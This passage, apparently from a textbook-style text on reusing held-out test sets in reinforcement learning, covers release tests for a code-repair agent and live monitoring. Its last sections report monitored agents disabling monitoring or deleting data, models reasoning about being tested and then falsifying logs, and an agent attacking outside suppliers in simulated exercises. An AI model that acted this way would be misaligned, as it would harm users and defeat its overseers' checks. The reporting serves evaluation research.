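4. If the bound reaches the minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays.

Thomas and colleagues explain the split using a search that considers only two policies, far fewer than real searches do. If the search tests both policies on all the data, it errs whenever either one wrongly passes, so its error rate can reach 2δ, where δ is the error rate allowed for a single test.

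Giving most of the data to the test is unusual, and it leaves the search short of episodes. The search therefore predicts which policies will pass, accounting for the size of the reserved set, and favors those. With few episodes, this overfits, and the search picks a policy that it predicts will pass easily but that then fails. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues limit how far a candidate can move from the old policy and set the limit by cross-validation within the search set. In the Mountain Car problem, with the most cautious kind of bound, this reduced the number of episodes needed for a safe improvement from 900 to 400.

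Their test data also differ from the repair company's, because the episodes record what the old policy did. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion paper, gives a way to compute a lower bound on a new policy's expected return from such records. It uses importance sampling, which reweights each episode. If the new policy would have been twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded actions, the episode's return counts double. The repair company can run its candidate on the test tasks, so it needs no reweighting, but the independence argument is the same.

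The choice of bound affects both the error rate and the number of episodes needed to confirm an improvement. Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds on artificial data with occasional very large values, which reweighted returns also tend to have. A concentration inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, never erred in 100,000 trials at each sample size, although a 5% error rate was allowed. Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as they grew. A bootstrap method, which estimates the distribution by resampling the data, stayed near 5% throughout. Neither the t-test nor the bootstrap has a strict guarantee. In the policy experiments, the bootstrap confirmed improvements with as few as 50 episodes, while the concentration inequality needed several hundred or more.

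### When the algorithm runs again and again

Thomas and colleagues also describe a version called Daedalus, which keeps collecting episodes and proposing new policies. When a policy passes its test and is expected to be the best so far, Daedalus adopts it and empties the reserved set. After a failed test, it keeps the reserved episodes, adds new ones, and tests another candidate on all of them.

Testing several candidates on the reserved episodes doesn't break the rule, because the search doesn't use data from those episodes and a failure doesn't change how the next candidate is found. The total risk over k tests is therefore at most kδ, as it is for candidates fixed in advance. Human developers are different because they inevitably learn from a failure.

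Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that never empties the reserved set. Its test results affect which policy collects the next episodes, and those episodes affect the next candidate, so old test data have some influence on policies they later help to judge. They accept that their proof no longer holds for this variant, but argue that the influence is slight and that the benefit of a larger test set far outweighs it. In their experiments, the variant wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and never in the other two problems, a small grid world and a simulation of online advertising.

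That is evidence that some reuse is harmless, but it covers a narrow case in which information about the test set can leak only through the choice of which policy to run next. A team that reads the transcripts of 54 failed repairs learns far more about its test set.

### From advertising to medicine and language models

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes related methods in use at Adobe. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues split the records from two banks' websites into training, validation and test sets by user, so that nobody appeared in more than one. They kept the policy with the best lower bound on the validation users and computed its final bound on the test users.

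They also found a case in which such a bound would have been misleading. On a hotel and entertainment company's website, one policy's estimated click rate began at about 10%, fell almost to zero within days and then recovered. A bound computed in the first days would soon have been badly wrong, however carefully the analysts had reserved their data, because the calculation assumes that future users will behave like past ones.

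The same procedure can limit behaviour other than poor performance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, let the user define a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy:

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Such algorithms are called *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In one experiment, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment after three to six months of simulated data.

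Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the procedure to language models. They use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and divide the prompts into a search set and a safety set. Training on the search set maximises the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a generous margin, below a threshold. The margin compensates for reusing the same prompts during training and makes the model more likely to pass the later test on the safety set.

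The finished model answers the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. The test uses an upper bound, because here a high number is bad:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here t comes from Student's distribution and depends on δ. If the bound is above the threshold, the procedure returns no solution, and the developers can go back to the original model.

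The procedure can return an unsafe model only if the model's true average cost is above the threshold and the upper bound is not. In that case the bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ, provided the safety prompts were not used in training.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ at 10%. All 30 candidates passed the test and were safe on a large held-out set. This result only just supports the guarantee, because a procedure with a true failure rate of 9.5% would produce 30 successes in a row about 5% of the time. The trials also resampled the same data, so they are less informative than trials on 30 separate datasets. Because no candidate failed, the experiment doesn't show that the test can stop an unsafe model.

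In a second experiment, they compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, at five thresholds. Both produced safe models at the three loosest thresholds, but only the new method did at the two strictest. There was one trial per threshold, and the more cautious training alone may explain the difference. The caution didn't seem to make the models less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It judged them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

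The guarantee has limits that Chittepu and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It holds only if live prompts resemble the safety prompts and the average cost is close to normally distributed. Because it applies to the average cost, a model judged safe may still give some harmful answers. It also covers only the harms that the cost model detects. Using independent prompts doesn't help if the scorer makes the same errors as the training reward.

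### The release test for the repair agent

The company now freezes its candidate and runs it on the 150 test tasks. After reviewers check the successful runs for copied fixes, 96 tasks (64%) count as solved. The incumbent's rate is 55%, and the company wants the one-sided 95% lower bound on the candidate's success rate to be at least that high.

If the tasks are independent and the score is roughly normally distributed, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 150), or 3.9 points, and the bound is:

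64 − 1.645 × 3.9 = 57.6%

Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't require a normal distribution, gives a margin of 10.0 points and a bound of 54.0%. But it still treats the 150 tasks as independent, and they come from only six repositories. With the design effect of 3.4 calculated earlier, they provide about as much information as 44 independent tasks. This raises the standard error to 7.2 points and lowers the bound from the normal approximation to about 52%.

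| Method | Lower bound | Verdict | Solved tasks needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, 150 independent tasks | 57.6% | Pass | 93 |
| Hoeffding, 150 independent tasks | 54.0% | Fail | 98 |
| Normal approximation, 44 effective tasks | 52% | Fail | 101 |

The same 96 solved tasks lead to opposite decisions depending on the method. The third method is the right one here because only it allows for clustering, so the company should not release the candidate. Hoeffding's bound is cautious about the shape of the distribution, which is hardly a concern for pass-or-fail results, but it doesn't account for the dependence between tasks, which matters here. Applying it to the six repository averages instead of the 150 tasks would require a margin of 50 points, which is too wide to be useful.

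Even so, the candidate may well be better than the incumbent. If its true solve rate is 64%, it has only about a one in three chance of solving the 101 tasks it needs. To raise that chance to 80%, the company would need roughly 180 effective tasks, for example five from each of 50 repositories. A small test set protects the incumbent mostly by rejecting nearly all candidates, including good ones.

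When better candidates have a low chance of passing, a larger share of the candidates that pass are no better than the incumbent. That share can be well above 5%, which is only the chance that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes. Suppose the company tests 100 candidates, each on fresh tasks, and 90 are exactly as good as the incumbent while 10 have a true solve rate of 64%. About 4.5 of the 90 will pass, and about 3.4 of the 10. More than half of the releases would then bring no improvement, even though every test was done correctly.

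Running the incumbent on the same tasks may make the test more sensitive. Suppose both agents solve the same 70 tasks, the candidate alone solves another 26, and the incumbent alone solves another 13. The candidate leads by 8.7 points. Only the 39 tasks on which the agents differ contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error of the lead is 4.1 points. The lower bound on the lead is 1.9 points, so the candidate passes. If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the bound would be slightly below zero.

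This calculation also ignores clustering. The lead remains significant only if the correlation between differences in the same repository is below about 0.03, and the company can't be sure of that with six repositories. Still, a paired comparison would have been a better plan than a fixed standard of 55%, if the company had chosen it in advance.

### What to write down before the test

If a company computes four bounds after seeing the score and reports the most favourable one, its choice of bound depends on the test results, even though it ran the candidate only once. The company therefore has to choose its analysis before the test, along with everything else that could change the verdict.

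| Item | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Candidate | One set of frozen weights, with its tools, instructions and time limit |
| Attempts | One per task, with the seed fixed |
| Solved task | The tests pass and reviewers find no copied fix |
| Standard | The incumbent's solve rate, 55% |
| Bound | One-sided 95%, normal approximation, design effect of 3.4 |
| Crashes and timeouts | Count as unsolved unless the company's own servers failed |
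| Broken tasks | Removed only if the reference solution also fails |
| Result | Pass or fail, reported to the people who decide on release |

The design effect is the hardest entry to justify because the company has only a rough estimate of it. The company may prefer to assume a larger value, but it can't wait for the test results and then decide that the clustering was milder than expected.

If the candidate fails, the incumbent stays in service. The company can't repeat the test with another seed, because each extra attempt gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. The company also can't fix a few of the failures and resubmit. The developers may open the test tasks and study every run to find out what went wrong, but the tasks then become validation tasks, and the next candidate needs a new test set.

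Developers also can't reuse a test set after a candidate passes. They now know that the candidate did well on these tasks, and they will build its successor from it. For this reason, Daedalus empties its reserved set after adopting a policy.

Rejecting the whole candidate is sometimes wasteful. For one-off decisions such as choosing a treatment, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to let a policy abstain on some cases instead. The method uses half of the data to find the best-looking policy and others that are nearly as good. It then builds policies that abstain wherever one of these others disagrees with the best-looking one, and uses the second half of the data to choose among them. A safe default can handle the cases on which the chosen policy abstains. The repair company might similarly send tickets to the incumbent when its top policies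 propose different fixes. But this combination would be a new candidate, so the company would have to design it before the release test or test it on new tasks.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

Evidence from supervised learning indicates that most popular benchmarks have held up well despite years of reuse, which suggests that reuse is less damaging in practice than the majority-vote attack implies.

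For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been reusing for years. They followed the original collection methods as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But classifiers that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. If researchers had mainly been fitting the quirks of the old images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old test sets had been reused.

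Roelofs and colleagues also found little evidence of substantial overfitting when they compared public and final scores in Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt had seen this earlier in a single contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, which is the opposite of overfitting, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

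One reason they suggest is that an entrant who uses the score only to check whether a new submission clearly beats the previous best learns very little from it, since most submissions set no new record. Their scoring method, the Ladder, limits entrants to this use of the score. They also noticed that the best entries tended to fail on the same photos, so chance differences between entries had less effect on the ranking.

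Reuse is sometimes more harmful. Roth found that repeated peeking inflated AUC by 0.040, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC and solve rates aren't directly comparable, but a few hundredths can easily decide between two good systems, and the repair agent missed its standard by three points.

Which of these cases reinforcement learning resembles depends largely on the size of the test set. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of error of 1 point on ImageNet's usual 50,000 test images. On the repair company's 150 tasks, the margin is 18 points before allowing for clustering. Adaptive reuse can make the error larger in both cases.

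Scores also vary more between training seeds in reinforcement learning than in image classification, so luck has a larger effect on which agent scores highest. The closest evidence from the field is the overfitting to tuning seeds described in the previous section. The automatic tuners in those experiments searched much harder than a team that checks a test set twice a year, so the repair company can't use the results to estimate how much overfitting a second look would cause. But given those results, it would be unwise to assume that Kaggle's good record carries over to reinforcement learning.

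Whether a test set can be reused also depends on the decision it informs. In the image studies, reused test sets still ranked classifiers correctly, which is enough for a researcher comparing methods. But a release test against a fixed standard requires an accurate score. An ImageNet classifier that had to reach a fixed accuracy could have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones, whatever the cause of the drop.

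Developers whose agents play generated levels don't need to settle any of this, because they can generate new test levels for every candidate with almost no effort. The repair company has to find new repositories, set them up and check the tasks by hand. Its test sets will therefore stay small, which puts it at greater risk from reuse than the entrants in a large Kaggle contest.

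## Ways to get more than one answer from a held-out set

The repair company's candidate solved 96 of its 150 test tasks, five fewer than it needed. Under the one-use rule, the company must build a new test set before it can try again. Building one may well take longer than improving the agent, so the developers have good reason to want a legitimate second attempt with the same set.

The company can get more than one answer from a held-out set by limiting what each test reveals, dividing the permitted error between several planned tests, or renewing the environments. A custodian or software can enforce whichever limit it chooses. The company has to decide all of this before its first test. It is too late to do so for its current test set, because the developers already know the score.

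### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present a method called Thresholdout. The developers never see the held-out data. They submit a candidate to a program, which compares its average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data. Before the first query, the developers set a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and the program adds random noise to the threshold. It then handles each query as follows:

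1. If the budget is used up, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the gap between the two averages is larger than the noisy threshold, with fresh noise added for this comparison.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The developers already knew this number, so they learn only that the two averages roughly agree, which is one bit of information.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

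The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means that replacing any single held-out data point would barely change the probability of any answer. A candidate built using these answers can therefore depend only weakly on the particular points in the set.

The repair company could use validation scores as the reference instead of training scores, since Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee holds for any source of the estimate. Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the comparison has no noise. A candidate that scores 62% on validation and 60% on the test tasks gets the answer 62%. One that scores 68% on validation and 58% on the test tasks gets an answer near 58%, and the budget falls by one.

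Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 held-out points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted each label by a vote among them. The classifier scored over 63% on both the training and the held-out data, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The held-out score was inflated because the analyst had already used the held-out set to pick the attributes.

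When she used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points instead, the overfitting to the held-out set essentially disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because the program returns the training average whenever the gap is within the threshold. The method did not suppress every discovery. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

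The experiment used less cautious settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. To see why, let m be the number of queries, B the budget, τ the tolerated error and β the risk of exceeding it. For a small budget, their theorem requires a held-out set of about this size:

n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

For 20 queries, a budget of one, a tolerance of 10 points and a risk of 5%, this guarantee requires about 1.1 million independent tasks. For 20 candidates fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require about 300. Better constants would narrow the difference, but a company with 150 tasks can't rely on the first guarantee.

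### Where environments break the assumptions

Thresholdout also assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the held-out points are independent, but tasks from the same repository aren't independent. If the company treats each repository as one unit, replacing a unit can change the average by up to 1/6 instead of 1/150, so the noise has to be 25 times as large to hide that change.

Clustering also makes candidates look overfitted when they are not. With six repositories in each tier, the validation and test scores each have a standard error of about 7.4 points, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 10.5. A candidate with the same true solve rate on both kinds of task would exceed a 4-point threshold about 70% of the time. If the test repositories happen to be harder, nearly every candidate will exceed it, and the budget will soon run out. The company could reduce this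 problem by comparing each candidate's lead over the incumbent on validation with its lead on test.

The repair agent's scores stay within the limit because it either solves a task or doesn't. Returns in other reinforcement learning problems can have a much wider range, for example when a controller usually saves a little energy but occasionally damages a pump. Developers can rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, but if the returns originally spanned 1,000 points, an error of 0.1 on the new scale is 100 points on the old one.

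### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. The organiser chooses a step size, and the Ladder reveals a new score, rounded to a multiple of the step, only when a submission beats the previous best score by more than the step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score.

Suppose the repair company uses a step of 5 points and enters the incumbent first:

| Submission | Actual test score | What the developers see |
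|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 55% | 55% |
| A | 57% | 55% |
| B | 61% | 60% |
| C | 63% | 60% |
| D | 66% | 65% |

The developers can't tell whether A was slightly better than the incumbent or much worse, so they can't combine many small lucky gains, as the majority-vote attack does.

The proof counts how many different histories a developer could see. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of η there can be at most about 1/η improvements. A short message can record when each one happened and what score appeared, which limits the number of possible histories and hence the number of candidates that could ever be submitted. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to all of them. With the best step size, the error after k submissions on n independent data points is at most of the order of:

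[log(kn) / n]^(1/3)

This error applies only to the best score so far, since the Ladder doesn't estimate the others. It grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but halving it takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times for fixed candidates. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n), and leave open whether the gap between this limit and the Ladder's error can be closed. For 20 submissions on 150 tasks, the Ladder's formula gives an error of 38 points before the unknown constant is applied, so it gives the repair company no useful guarantee.

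The Ladder does much better in practice than this worst case. Blum and Hardt also built a version that needs no step size and releases a new score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Under the attack on 4,000 labels, this version's bias was no larger than expected from chance among that many random submissions, even after they adapted the attack to it. When they rescored the 1,785 submissions to the photo contest, only two entries changed places in the final top ten, and three in the public top ten.

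A threshold of one standard error corresponds to a significance level of about 15%, and Blum and Hardt call this use of the test mainly heuristic. The threshold is adequate for a ranking that later submissions can correct, but too lenient for a release decision.

### Dividing the permitted error

A release decision requires only a pass or a fail. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows that if developers learn only this result, they can test several candidates on the same held-out set with a modest loss of reliability, even if they build each candidate after the previous one has failed.

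Until the first pass, the developers hear only "fail", so they submit the candidates they would have submitted if every answer were automatically "fail". That list doesn't depend on the test set, so the union bound for fixed candidates applies. If the company plans s tests and stops at the first pass, the total risk of approving a bad candidate is at most s times the risk in each test.

The table applies this to the repair company, using a total risk of 5%, a standard of 55% and the 44 effective tasks calculated earlier. The last column gives the chance that a candidate with a true solve rate of 64% passes any one test.

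| Planned tests | Risk allowed in each | Solved tasks needed, out of 150 | Chance that a 64% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 101 | 34% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 104 | 24% |
| 5 | 1% | 107 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 109 | 12% |

Each test is harder to pass, but the company gets more attempts. If it had five candidates of this quality and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 60% of the time. When the candidates are tested on the same tasks, their results are correlated, so the chance is lower.

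The company could divide the risk unequally, allowing 4% for the first test and keeping 1% for a second. The first candidate would then need to solve 102 tasks, only one more than with a single test, and a second candidate would need to solve 107. This is probably the best trade-off in this section for a team that expects its first candidate to pass but wants a second chance if it fails.

This argument holds only if the people who work on the agent learn nothing beyond the verdict, so they can't be told that a candidate missed by five tasks or which repository it failed on. They have to look for the agent's weaknesses on the validation tasks instead. This is frustrating after a narrow failure, but even a manager's hint that the result was close gives them too much information.

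Stopping at the first pass is also essential. If the company keeps using the set until k candidates have passed, Nakkiran and Błasiok's bound on the total risk rises to sᵏ times the risk in each test. With five tests and two passes, each test could have a risk of only 0.2%. Nakkiran and Błasiok also recommend using a separate held-out set to measure how good a successful candidate is.

### Renewing the environments

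When new test environments take little work to make, the simplest solution is to make more, but developers still have to check that they are new. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of how learners acquire skills over a long series of tasks, has a private set of new puzzle rules and generates a new example for every use of a rule. Its designers started with 98 candidate rules for the first private set and kept 50. They dropped six of the candidates because the program that solves each one also solved one to three of 1,920 public tasks.

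Where environments can't be generated, the system in use can supply new data. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, do this repeatedly for problems that change over time, such as treating a patient whose response to insulin drifts. Like Thomas and colleagues, they use one part of the recorded episodes to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it, but their test forecasts how the candidate and the current safe policy will perform in a future episode. They adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast performance is above the upper bound on the safe policy's. They then collect more episodes with the chosen policy and repeat the process.

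For the forecast, the method uses importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have done in every past episode, then fits a curve to the estimates. To see how uncertain the curve is, the method randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors many times and refits the curve to each altered history.

A test in a simulated recommendation system, where users' interests changed with the seasons, compared this method with one that assumed nothing changes. Both methods aimed to limit the cases in which they made the system worse to at most 5%.

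| Speed of change | Forecasting method | Method that assumes no change | Forecasting without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The method that assumed no change failed most often when change was slow. Slow change made its estimates wrong but not noisy enough to keep it from replacing the safe policy, whereas fast change made them so noisy that it rarely reached the confidence required to do so. Last year's test set may therefore not be close enough even for a company whose tickets change gradually.

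Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that each safety test should use data from no earlier test. They reuse old test data anyway because the additional episodes narrow the confidence intervals, and they judge the resulting error negligible compared with the error from ignoring change. The near-5% failure rates support this judgment, but they didn't compare against a version that uses fresh data for every test, so their results don't isolate the effect of reuse. The method also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the change and that performance changes smoothly, which excludes sudden breaks such as a damaged robot or a new product line.

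With customers' permission, the repair company can turn their tickets into test tasks in the same way. Each task needs a known working repair, and this can bias the set. If most of the repairs come from the incumbent, the set will mostly contain bugs the incumbent can fix, and a better candidate will have little room to score higher. The company should have people repair a random sample of tickets, including ones the incumbent failed. It should also run the incumbent on every new set, because a set collected in March may be harder than February's.

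### An outside custodian

All these limits fail if developers can open the test set whenever they like, so one remedy is to have someone else keep it. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test how well a system learns unfamiliar puzzles, show how this works and what can go wrong.

The latest version is particularly relevant to reinforcement learning because its puzzles are games, and an agent has to discover their rules and goals by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains who may use each of its three sets, and *Schema* (2026), a method for learning such games, gives the sizes of the sets.

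| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone may play them or run an agent on them |
| Semi-private | 55 | The organisers test models that run on an outside company's servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The organisers run the official competition |

The semi-private set exists because companies don't hand over their best models. The organisers have to send the games to the model, so the model's owner could in principle record them. For the fully private set, the submitted code runs where the tasks are stored, so the tasks are never sent out. *Continual-ARC* copies this arrangement because its public answers are easy to look up and a rule can't prevent people from doing so.

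The first version of ARC-AGI released too many scores, even though its tasks stayed secret. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that competitions over four years allowed about 10,000 evaluations, which led the benchmark's creators to suspect overfitting. For the second version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that commercial services have already received the 120 semi-private tasks, which creates some risk of leakage.

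The rules set by whoever holds the test set can also change the system being tested. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system solved 76.1% of the public evaluation tasks in Land's own measurement and 72.9% of the semi-private tasks in the official run. Land says a data-retention restriction in the official run lowered accuracy and changed the cost, which was $39 per task instead of $20. The 3-point gap might come from the restriction, overfitting to the public tasks, or chance, since 120 independent tasks give a standard error of about 4 points.

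On ARC-AGI-3, such a gap would be even harder to interpret. Its designers deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. This makes the benchmark a demanding test of generalisation, but it also means that a drop in score from the public to the private set doesn't show how much a system has overfitted. Developers who want to measure overfitting need two sets of the same difficulty.

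Most researchers can't use the private games, so they report results on the 25 public ones. *Schema* and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) both did this. The second paper hid the benchmark's name from its agents but warns that two of its models were released after the games and might recognise them anyway. It treats its nearly perfect scores as evidence about the public set only.

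The repair company owns its model's weights, so it doesn't need an outside organisation. A small team that doesn't report to the developers can run the candidate on its own machines. The team also has to review the successful runs for copied fixes, which is most of the work.

### Software that rejects a second test

Software can enforce part of the rule with almost no overhead. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) argues that researchers have long known how to avoid leakage but that their tools don't stop them from causing it. Roth's software has two commands for measuring a model. Users can run "evaluate" on training and validation data as often as they like, and the software counts the runs on the validation set. They can run "assess" only on test data, and only once.

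When a user splits a dataset, the software computes a fingerprint of each part's contents and records which part is for testing. After the first assessment, it marks the test part's fingerprint as used. A second assessment then stops with an error, even if the user has switched to another model.

Roth lists five gaps:

- The record lasts for one session, so restarting the program clears it.
- The software can't fingerprint some kinds of data, and these escape the check without a warning.
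- Assessing five models on the same test set would amount to selecting on it. Roth lists this as a gap, although the guard as he specifies it would reject the second model.
- Splitting the same data again with another seed produces new fingerprints, so the user can run another assessment on a test set that contains many of the old examples.
- The user can leak answers into the data before splitting it, for instance by adding a column calculated from them.

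Users can also turn the checks off with one setting, so the software prevents accidents but not deliberate cheating. Roth, who distributes it, says that nobody has yet tested whether it reduces leakage in code that people write. The software covers only supervised learning on tables of data.

The idea should carry over to environments if the company moves the record off the developers' machines. A test server could hold the tasks, store a fingerprint of each candidate's weights, and compare the number of tests run with the number planned. It should record individual repositories instead of whole test sets, so that a used repository doesn't appear unused when the same 40 are regrouped into new tiers. It should also return only the verdict, because the calculation for repeated tests is valid only if the developers see nothing else.

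## Monitoring a policy in live use

Suppose a later candidate passes its release test on 150 new tasks, and the company prepares to give it all 5,000 daily tickets. The pass is good evidence about the candidate's average solve rate on similar tasks, but much weaker evidence about rare failures, tickets unlike the test tasks, and how the agent behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. The company can learn about these only by monitoring the agent in live use.

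### Failures too rare for the test

Some failures, such as deleting a customer's data, matter far more than an unsolved ticket. If the agent deletes data on a share p of tasks, the probability that it never does so in 150 independent tasks is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which is just under 5% when p is 2%. Seeing no deletions in 150 tasks therefore rules out rates above about 2% at 95% confidence, but a 2% rate would still mean 100 deletions a day across 5,000 tickets. With the 44 effective tasks calculated earlier, the limit is 6.6%, or 330 deletions a day. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 independent tasks.

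Serious failures can be rarer still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff with both Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 0.063% of Astra's runs and 0.135% of Sol's. At Sol's rate, a test with 150 independent tasks would contain no such action 82% of the time.

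### Conditions that change after the test

Every release test assumes that future tickets will resemble the test tasks. Chandak and colleagues, whose forecasting method allows for gradual change, point out that if an environment can change arbitrarily, past data say nothing about future performance. Even small changes can matter. They prove that from one episode to the next, a policy's expected return can change by at most:

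γ × R_max × ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, ε_P limits the total change in the probabilities of what happens after an action, and ε_R limits the change in the average reward. If γ is 0.99, the largest reward is 1 and the rewards don't change, an ε_P of 0.001 allows the return to move by up to 9.9, when the return can't exceed 100. The limit is this large because a tiny change can affect every step of a long episode. Chandak and colleagues construct an environment that reaches the limit, so no better one holds in general.

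The agent also changes the situations it meets. If it handles easy bugs well, customers may start sending harder ones and may stop checking its repairs. After a few months, it will have written much of the code it works on. The company collected its test tasks before any of this happened, so none of them can test how well the agent handles these changes.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it infers that someone is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

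How often a model identifies a test depends on the question it is asked. On a small set of SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the task's motivation, but did so about 90% of the time when asked about its origin. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, provided the models answer honestly. They didn't measure whether models act on what they notice.

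In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), researchers at OpenAI studied a broader habit, *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. During one stretch of reinforcement learning for the model o3, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch contained no alignment training, so the increase came from capability training alone.

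In live use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. But a low rate doesn't prove that the model has stopped reasoning this way. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, written metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its metagaming.

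Newer models have higher rates of evaluation awareness. In the replay of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so written awareness doesn't explain its improvement, though unwritten awareness might. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found written awareness in 50.6% of its runs with Astra at maximum effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

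Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know whether it would attack targets it believed were real.

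The repair company can't settle this by adding more test tasks of the same kind. Tasks built from real tickets are probably harder for the policy to recognise as tests, but only live work is certain to be real.

### Shadow running, canary release and full traffic

The company can increase the agent's exposure in stages.

| Stage | Tickets the agent handles for customers | What the stage can detect | What it can miss |
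|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | Crashes, high costs, forbidden actions, disagreements with the incumbent | How customers respond and what the repairs lead to |
| Canary release | 250 a day | Large rises in failures | Small rises and very rare failures |
| Full traffic | 5,000 a day | Smaller rises and rarer failures | Faults that no measure records |

In *shadow running*, the new agent receives copies of live tickets while the incumbent handles the originals. The new agent's repairs go to reviewers or automatic checks and never reach a customer. One day gives the company 5,000 realistic tickets. If none leads to a destructive action, and the tickets are independent, the rate of destructive actions is probably below 0.06%.

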